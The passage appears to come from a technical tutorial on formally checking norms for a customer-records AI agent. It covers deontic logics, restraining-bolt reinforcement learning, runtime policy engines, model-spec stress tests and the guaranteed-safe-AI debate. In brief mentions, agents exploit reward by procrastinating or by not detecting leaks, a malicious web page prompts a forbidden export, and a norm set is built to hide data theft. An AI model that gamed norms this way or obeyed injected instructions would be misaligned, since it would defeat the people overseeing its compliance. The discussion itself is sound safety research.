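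The published test of compliance can allow a violation because it checks only one step ahead. Suppose the records agent must eventually send a notice, and its current policy is to send it at once. Waiting for an hour and then following the current policy also leads to a notice, so the test allows the action "wait". If waiting earns more reward, the algorithm replaces "send" with "wait". The agent then waits forever, because the policy has one fixed action per state. Running a model checker on the final policy would catch this, and Makarova and Abbas checked the final policies in their experiments.

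### Training under norms

Training can teach an agent to wait in another way. The restraining bolt, a technique named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*, gives an agent extra reward whenever it satisfies a specification. In *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (AIhub, 2025), Emery Neufeld and Agata Ciabattoni explain why this fails for conditional norms. Take the norm "if pedestrians are at a crossing, nearby vehicles must stop." As a material conditional, it is vacuously true whenever there are no pedestrians, so a car earns the extra reward on an empty road. This gives the car an incentive to seek out vacuous satisfaction, and it may learn to prolong its journey instead of reaching its destination, which Neufeld and Ciabattoni call procrastination.

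They report that in some scenarios no choice of rewards works, and simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose the records agent gains 5 points by skipping a required notice and loses 1 point for each idle hour. It receives a bonus of b points each time it fulfils a duty to notify and for each hour in which no such duty applies.

- To make sending the notice worthwhile, b must be more than 5.
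- To make idling unprofitable, b must be less than 1.

No bonus meets both conditions. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) therefore punish violations instead of rewarding compliance. With a penalty of 6 points, skipping the notice loses 1 point overall, while an idle hour still loses 1 point and earns nothing. They call the result a normative restraining bolt.

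Penalties can also represent contrary-to-duty norms. If N1 and N3 each have their own penalty, a leak followed by a notice incurs a smaller total penalty than a leak followed by silence. This order matches our ranking of worlds for system E. But an agent can still gain by avoiding a norm's trigger, for example by not looking for leaks if the penalty depends on detecting them.

Someone also has to choose the penalties, which the 2024 method does by trial and error, and the agent must train again whenever the norms change. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an earlier method of Neufeld's that doesn't require deciding how much reward offsets a violation. The agent learns to estimate each action's future reward and future violations. It then picks the action with the most expected reward from those with the fewest expected violations. But a simple count of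 violations treats a leaked record the same as a late log entry.

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan), the paper behind the AIhub article, treats each norm as a separate objective and ranks the norms. An algorithm then computes penalties large enough that an optimal policy violates the norms as little as possible, giving priority to those ranked highest. The company can also switch individual norms off and on. In one grid world, an agent must avoid dangerous areas but also reach a market by a deadline, and the deadline has priority. The agent enters a dangerous area once because there is no other way to the market. It then declines a second shortcut that would earn more.

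The guarantee applies only if the agent has learned optimal behaviour. Researchers can check this in a small grid world, but for a large problem they usually have to rely on test runs.

### Blocking actions at run time

Software can also stop a forbidden action just before it happens, whatever the agent has learned, but this doesn't teach the agent to comply. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas trained agents in 24 random grid worlds behind a shield, a program that blocks actions that would violate an obligation. When the agents learned only from the reward, their average probability of complying without the shield fell below 0.2. A company that relies on a shield during training may therefore need to keep it afterwards.

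AgenticRei, the policy engine from *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, works in three steps:

1. It intercepts each tool call or message to another agent and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource.
2. It looks up the policies and returns "permit", "prohibit" or "default-deny". The last applies if no rule matches, or if the engine fails or takes too long.
3. It lets a permitted action go ahead. Otherwise, the agent receives a message that the action violates the policy.

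The language model plays no part in the decision, so the engine still blocks a forbidden export if a malicious web page causes the agent to attempt one.

The engine enforces prohibitions but only monitors obligations, because no filter can make an agent act. In one example, an agent may install software but must then notify the head of security. The engine records this obligation before it returns the result of the installation, adds a reminder to the result and raises an alert if the deadline passes.

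N3 fits this mechanism badly because the engine attaches duties to actions it has permitted, whereas N3 imposes a duty after a forbidden one. If the engine detects a disclosure, it blocks the action, so there is no leak to report. If it misses the disclosure, it doesn't record a duty to notify the customer. The company needs some other way to detect leaks, such as an audit of outgoing messages, before N3 can take effect.

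The evidence for AgenticRei consists of a prototype, worked policy examples and preliminary timings. Each decision took less than 10 milliseconds on a single machine, so speed should not be an obstacle. The prototype only simulates the verification of credentials, and its integration with production agent platforms is unfinished. The timings don't measure how often the engine would classify real actions correctly. If the records agent copies a customer's address into an ordinary support message, the engine may check only whether the agent is permitted to send a message. According to the paper, Rei, the underlying policy language, lacks static analysis for conflicts, so a company would still need to check its norms before deployment.

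### Stress-testing prose specifications

AI companies also train language models on long prose documents that describe how the models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for conflicts in such documents by looking for queries on which models disagree. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values. They then had language models write queries that force a choice between the two values in a pair, including versions in which the user already favours one of them. One query asks for a paragraph, with no caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs.

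Filtering left more than 410,000 queries, and the researchers analysed a varied subset of about 300,000. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the researchers used the standard deviation of the scores to measure disagreement. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 queries.

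Zhang and colleagues then tested whether disagreement reveals faults in a specification. Three models judged the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, and the majority decided. An answer failed if the verdict was "non-compliant" or "ambiguous". Each column covers a sample of 1,000 queries:

| | All queries | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among OpenAI's models |
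|---|---|---|---|
| At least one answer fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five answers fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

They treat the last row as a sign of a faulty specification and emphasise its 4.6-fold rise. But failures of every kind become more common when models disagree. Among queries with at least one failure, the share on which all five answers fail is about 5% in the first column and 6% in the other two. Disagreement is a good way to find violations, but there is little reason from these figures to think it singles out contradictions.

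The judges are another source of uncertainty. Pairs of them agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. In a sample of queries with high disagreement, all five answers failed for 9.7% of queries by majority vote, but for 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that most of the disagreements arise because the judges interpret the specification differently. For example, one judge accepted a homeschooling curriculum without evolution or climate change because it contained no false statements, while another rejected it because the omissions made it inaccurate.

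A counterexample from this search is a query with a handful of answers that judges reject. A logical conflict exists only if every possible answer breaks some norm. Five failed answers can't establish this, because a sixth might comply. In one case, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and the judges found that the refusals violated the specification. Since all five refused, the result doesn't show whether writing the essay would also have violated it.

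Zhang and colleagues' best candidate for a real contradiction concerns requests for information that might be dangerous but also has legitimate uses. Refusing conflicts with the principle "assume best intentions", while answering may conflict with the safety rules. Whether this is a contradiction depends on exactly when each principle applies, which the specification leaves open. To settle this, someone would have to write both principles as conditional norms, add the facts of the request, and use a model finder to search for an answer that satisfies both. The stress test is useful for choosing which requests to formalize first.

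## Judge what a clean result leaves open

A norm set can pass every check and still let an agent do harm. The search may have stopped before reaching a counterexample, the result might differ in another logic, the formulas may not match the policy's meaning, and the domain theory may leave out things the agent can do.

### Norms with only infinite models

Suppose the company wants the records agent to review everything it does. The domain theory and the new norm are:

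- The agent carries out at least one action.
- Every review is an action.
- Nothing is earlier than itself, and if x is earlier than y and y is earlier than z, then x is earlier than z.
- For every action, the agent must carry out a strictly later review.

In SDL, axiom D guarantees an ideal world in which the agent obeys the norm. The first action in that world needs a later review, that review needs a later review, and the chain can never loop back or end. An agent that kept reviewing forever would comply, so the norms are consistent. But Nitpick will find no model with any finite number of actions.

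A false claim can also look true when the search finds no countermodel. For example, without the norm, the domain theory does not imply that some action has no later review, because an endless chain of reviews is a countermodel. Nitpick finds no countermodel, however, because every finite structure has a last action, which has no later review.

Here the endless duty is probably a drafting mistake, and exempting reviews from review gives a small model. N-Check uses finite traces, so it would report a conflict for the endless duty. But a valid requirement, such as a backup job always having to schedule the next backup, can have the same structure.

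A search that finds no model can prove inconsistency if a theorem limits the size of the smallest model. The test for permissions in SDL provides such a limit for norms without conditions or nested operators. If a norm set with 50 permissions is consistent, it has a model with one ideal world for each permission, plus the actual world. So if a search covers every structure with up to 51 worlds and finds no model, the set is inconsistent. A search that runs out of time at 30 worlds could have missed a larger model.

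### What a program can always decide

A problem is decidable if some program always stops with the right answer. Whether a formula is a theorem is decidable for propositional SDL. Benzmüller and colleagues note that it is also decidable for system E. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936 that it is undecidable for first-order logic.

The difficulty affects only some queries. A systematic search for proofs will eventually find one if the conclusion follows, and a systematic search through finite structures will eventually find a countermodel if a finite one exists. With unlimited time, running both searches therefore fails to give an answer only when the conclusion doesn't follow and every countermodel is infinite, as with the unreviewed action.

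Higher-order logic is harder still, because no proof system can derive every formula that is valid under its standard semantics. Benzmüller and colleagues use Leon Henkin's more liberal semantics, which also admits nonstandard models. Proofs remain correct under the standard semantics. A countermodel could in theory be nonstandard, but Nitpick returns only finite countermodels, which are always standard.

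Some parts of these logics are decidable. In the guarded fragment of first-order logic, a basic relation must limit each quantifier, as in "for every v that is ideal relative to w". SDL fits this pattern because O concerns only ideal worlds. System E doesn't, because a best world must be at least as good as every other world that meets the condition. But System E's truth conditions need only two variables for worlds. Michael Mortimer proved in 1975 that a first-order formula with two variables has a finite model if it has any model. Stating that the ranking is transitive takes three variables, so his result doesn't cover transitive rankings. This is consistent with Parent and Benzmüller's result that a transitive ranking under the max rule can force a model to be infinite.

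If a company's norms quantify over customers, records and times, it can restore the guarantee by fixing the number of each in advance, which turns "every customer" into a finite list. The verdict then applies only to companies with those same numbers of customers, records and times.

Benzmüller and colleagues claim that undecidability often doesn't hinder efficient experiments. Their data-protection case supports this, but it contains only two people and two items of data. A larger case is the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that everyone who acts for a purpose has a right to freedom and well-being. Isabelle verified a formal version, and its provers helped find and fix minor problems in the argument. But people wrote the intermediate steps, and the provers filled in the gaps between them.

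Benzmüller and colleagues also report that model finders failed on a logic of time and agency, the same problem we saw with the EU AI Act. They made no comparison with rival provers for conditional deontic logics with quantifiers because they knew of none. The evidence therefore supports saying that model finders often succeed on small norm sets with finite models, but it gives no success rate for a company with hundreds of norms.

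### When two logics disagree

Every verdict of consistency is relative to a logic. Benzmüller and colleagues expect the search for the most suitable deontic logic to remain open for quite some time, so it makes sense to check important norms in more than one. The pattern of results can help to explain a failure:

| Norms and facts | SDL | System E with best worlds | Chellas's minimal logic | Likely cause |
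|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 to N3, after a leak | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent | A contrary-to-duty norm |
| Keep the log; delete the log | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent | Conflicting instructions |
| Notify after a leak; may withhold the notice if the police ask; both have happened | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent | An exception |
| Must email the auditor; need not email the auditor | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | One norm denies the other |

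The norms in the first row need a logic with conditional obligation. In the second row, the auditor and the privacy officer have to settle their disagreement, and the pass in Chellas's logic means only that the logic can record that they disagree. In the third, someone should confirm that the company meant the permission as an exception. Switching to another of these logics won't help with the last row.

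The formulas tested sometimes differ between columns. N3 is translated as d → On in SDL and as O(n/d) in system E, so a disagreement may come from the translation.

Comparison is easier when two logics use the same formulas and one proves everything that the other proves. SDL proves everything that Chellas's logic does, so norms that are consistent in SDL are also consistent in Chellas's logic, and a second check adds nothing. Conversely, a safeguard proved in Chellas's logic also holds in SDL. If only SDL proves it, the safeguard depends on a principle that Chellas's logic lacks, usually the aggregation of obligations. The company should then find out which principle the proof uses and whether it accepts that principle for these norms. A majority vote among logics would be a poor substitute, because in most of the logics we compared, "mail the report or burn it" follows from "mail the report",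 so a vote would always overrule the objection to this inference.

### Terms without fixed boundaries

Even in the right logic, the formulas may not mean what the policy means. Some mismatches are translation errors, and others arise because the policy's terms have no fixed boundary, which legal philosophers call open texture. For example, if a caller asks whether Ms Ito is a customer and the agent answers that it has no record of her, it is unclear whether the agent has disclosed a customer record. The same question arises if the agent publishes the number of customers with unpaid bills in each postcode, and one postcode has a single customer.

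Benzmüller and colleagues say that their method doesn't eliminate this problem, and they recommend that experts use the tools to try out several precise versions of a vague term. For the records agent, this could mean running each query under a narrow and a broad definition of disclosure. If another norm requires the agent to publish the postcode totals, the norms are consistent under the narrow definition but conflict under the broad one, because publishing the totals is then a disclosure, which N1 forbids. The company then knows that it must decide this case. If both definitions gave the same answer, it could leave the choice of definition open for that query.

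The broad definition is the cautious choice for N1, because it widens the ban. But it also makes N3 require a breach notice whenever the agent publishes totals, so customers would get many needless alarms.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues face the same difficulty with "harm" in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalize in general, and suggest defining harm for a particular context or using several specifications at once. Both approaches cover only the readings that someone has thought of, and new borderline cases will turn up once the agent is in use.

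### Norm sets that are incomplete or harmful

A customer writes to the records agent that she has chest pains and can't speak on the phone. An ambulance crew needs her address, which is in her record, but N1 forbids the agent from disclosing it. The norms are consistent, but nobody considered this case when writing them.

Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's 1950 remark that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable situation. They list how to tell when a rule set is sufficient among the open problems, and call for formal criteria for when to stop adding rules. A company can make its norm set complete in a purely logical sense by forbidding everything that no norm allows. Every act is then either forbidden or permitted, but the agent still doesn't get the customer an ambulance.

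Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that exhaustive rules are possible only in small controlled environments, and that elsewhere acting responsibly sometimes means breaking a norm. In one of their examples, a robot guide dog is told to go forward at a green light but moves back because a car is running the red. They propose that agents give reasons for deliberate violations and that enforcers waive the penalty when a violation is justified. This would help the customer with chest pains, but an agent allowed to override N1 for a good reason might also override it for a bad one. The proposal is conceptual, and Slavkovik and colleagues chose not to test it on an implemented system.

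A norm set can also be harmful by design. To construct one, we can keep the formulas of N1 and N3 and change what the letters stand for:

| Formula | Records policy | Harmful policy |
|---|---|---|
| d | The agent discloses a customer record | The agent warns a customer that thieves have their data |
| n | The agent sends a breach notice | The agent sends a false all-clear |
| O¬d | It must not disclose records | It must not warn customers |
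| O(n/d) | If it discloses a record, it must send a notice | If it warns a customer, it must send a false all-clear |

The two policies differ only in the comments of the Isabelle file, which the provers and Nitpick ignore, so every query has the same answer for both. The harmful norms have a model, even after the agent has warned someone. Each norm can apply, the agent can violate each, neither is redundant, and no part of either is idle. If we add a definition by which phoning a customer about the theft counts as a warning, a prover will confirm, as a safeguard, that the agent must not phone.

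Someone could expose the harmful policy by adding a wanted behaviour, such as "a customer whose data is stolen learns of it within 72 hours", and checking whether the norms allow it. But the people who wrote this policy would be unlikely to add that query, so some of the safeguards should come from people who did not write the norms, including some who represent the customers.

A more ambitious reply is to add a general moral principle to the premises. Benzmüller and colleagues mention a proposal to use Gewirth's principle to limit the impact of advanced AI. In their formal version, a right to well-being means that others ought not to interfere with it. If we also assume that hiding the theft interferes with the customer's well-being, the ban on warnings leads to a contradiction. But this result depends heavily on the additional assumption, and we can't use a prover to decide whether to accept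 it. Gewirth's argument is also controversial, and the verified proof shows only that his conclusion follows from the formal premises.

### What the domain theory leaves out

Suppose the domain theory lists email and the shared folder as the agent's only outside channels. With both closed, a prover confirms that the agent cannot disclose a record. But whenever the agent's software crashes, it sends an outside vendor a report containing the last record the agent opened. The domain theory omits these reports, so a record can leave the company even though the proof is correct.

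Facts in the domain theory can also go out of date. Calinescu and colleagues point out that a person's consent may need renewal only after days or weeks, while an agent makes decisions in fractions of a second. The reliability of a rule that tests for consent therefore depends on the agent's last update.

A partial remedy is for the domain theory to assume that anything on the agent's computer may reach an outsider unless a named barrier prevents it. The proof then fails until someone names a barrier for crash reports. But the barriers may not work as described, and too many pessimistic assumptions make every useful action look like a leak.

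### The debate on formal guarantees

The same trade-off is central to a wider debate about formal guarantees for AI. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone is not enough for powerful AI systems, because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. They propose that such systems carry a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

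- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A world model describes how the system affects its environment.
- A verifier provides evidence that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

In norm checking, the norms correspond to the specification and the domain theory to part of the world model. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that improves with computing time. The world model should cover every effect relevant to the specification and, if feasible, overapproximate these effects by allowing for everything that could happen and perhaps more.

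In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but this proved nothing about the landing. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. To predict exactly how a new virus affects people, he argues, one would have to simulate a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

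He adds that nobody can easily confirm that a proof describes the machine in front of them. This applies to the records agent, whose developers may give it a new tool the day after the check.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar criticism of the biological models in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for AI safety work.

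One reader replied to Dickson's post that he chose a harder problem than the proposals do. Showing that a DNA synthesizer can't make certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. This is a fair answer for a fixed list of pathogens, but it doesn't help with an unknown one.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) defends the wider programme. A model can be accurate without being exact, for example by predicting only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Such a model doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions. A monitor can compare the running system with the model's predictions and switch to a more cautious backup if they diverge. The post also argues that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit.

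One critic in the comments asked how anyone could overapproximate human psychology, which a specification against manipulation would seem to require. Another called it risible to claim that such approximations could be both sound and informative, and added that a monitor would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. A monitor would still be useful, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor can detect when the model is wrong. The question about psychology is harder to answer. A model in which any message might manipulate any reader would be sound, but it would rule out every message to a customer.

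Later work has not settled the dispute. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, but says that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that safety, trust and general intelligence are incompatible under strict definitions. Under these definitions, a safe system never makes a false claim, and a generally intelligent one always matches or exceeds human ability. The records agent doesn't have to do either, so the result doesn't rule out a proof that it obeys N1.

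More modest guarantees look easier to achieve. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example, in which software extracts the algorithm a neural network has learned for adding numbers and rewrites it as ordinary code. A verification tool then proves the code correct for all numbers. *Containment Verification* (2026) leaves the AI unverified and proves properties of the software around it for every action the AI could output.

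The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of the world a guarantee can cover. A company can realistically hope to prove that every email the records agent sends passes a filter, but not that the filter recognises every customer record or that no customer comes to harm.

### What a report of a check should disclose

"The norms passed" tells a reader very little. Calinescu and colleagues specify what each stage of their process hands on to the next, but not what a report of the checks should contain. The limits above suggest at least five items. For the three queries we put to Isabelle, the report might look like this:

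| Item | Example for the records agent |
|---|---|
| Logic | System E under the opt rule; every possible condition has a best world |
| Bounds | Up to six worlds and 60 seconds per query |
| Assumptions | Every email of a record to an outsider is a disclosure; in the first query, the agent has disclosed a record |
| Untranslated norms | "Treat customers with courtesy"; the 72-hour deadline, which is only part of what n stands for |
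| Queries and results | Norms consistent after a leak: yes, model with two worlds. Duty to notify after an emailed disclosure: no, countermodel with three worlds. Ban on emailing records to outsiders: yes, proof |

The bounds don't weaken these three results, because each query ended with a proof, a model or a countermodel. They matter when a search finds nothing. The report should then state "no model with up to six worlds" instead of "inconsistent", and list separately the sizes at which the search ran out of time.

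The list of queries should include the queries that failed and those that led to repairs. Otherwise a company could try twenty safeguards and publish the three that hold. The list should also name who proposed each safeguard, since a list written entirely by the people who wrote the norms will share their blind spots. For each vague term, the report should give the definition used and any borderline cases the company decided.

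To address Dickson's point about the machine in front of us, the report should identify the exact versions of the norm file and the agent's tool list. If the deployed agent has a tool missing from the list, the company needs to update the domain theory and run the queries again.
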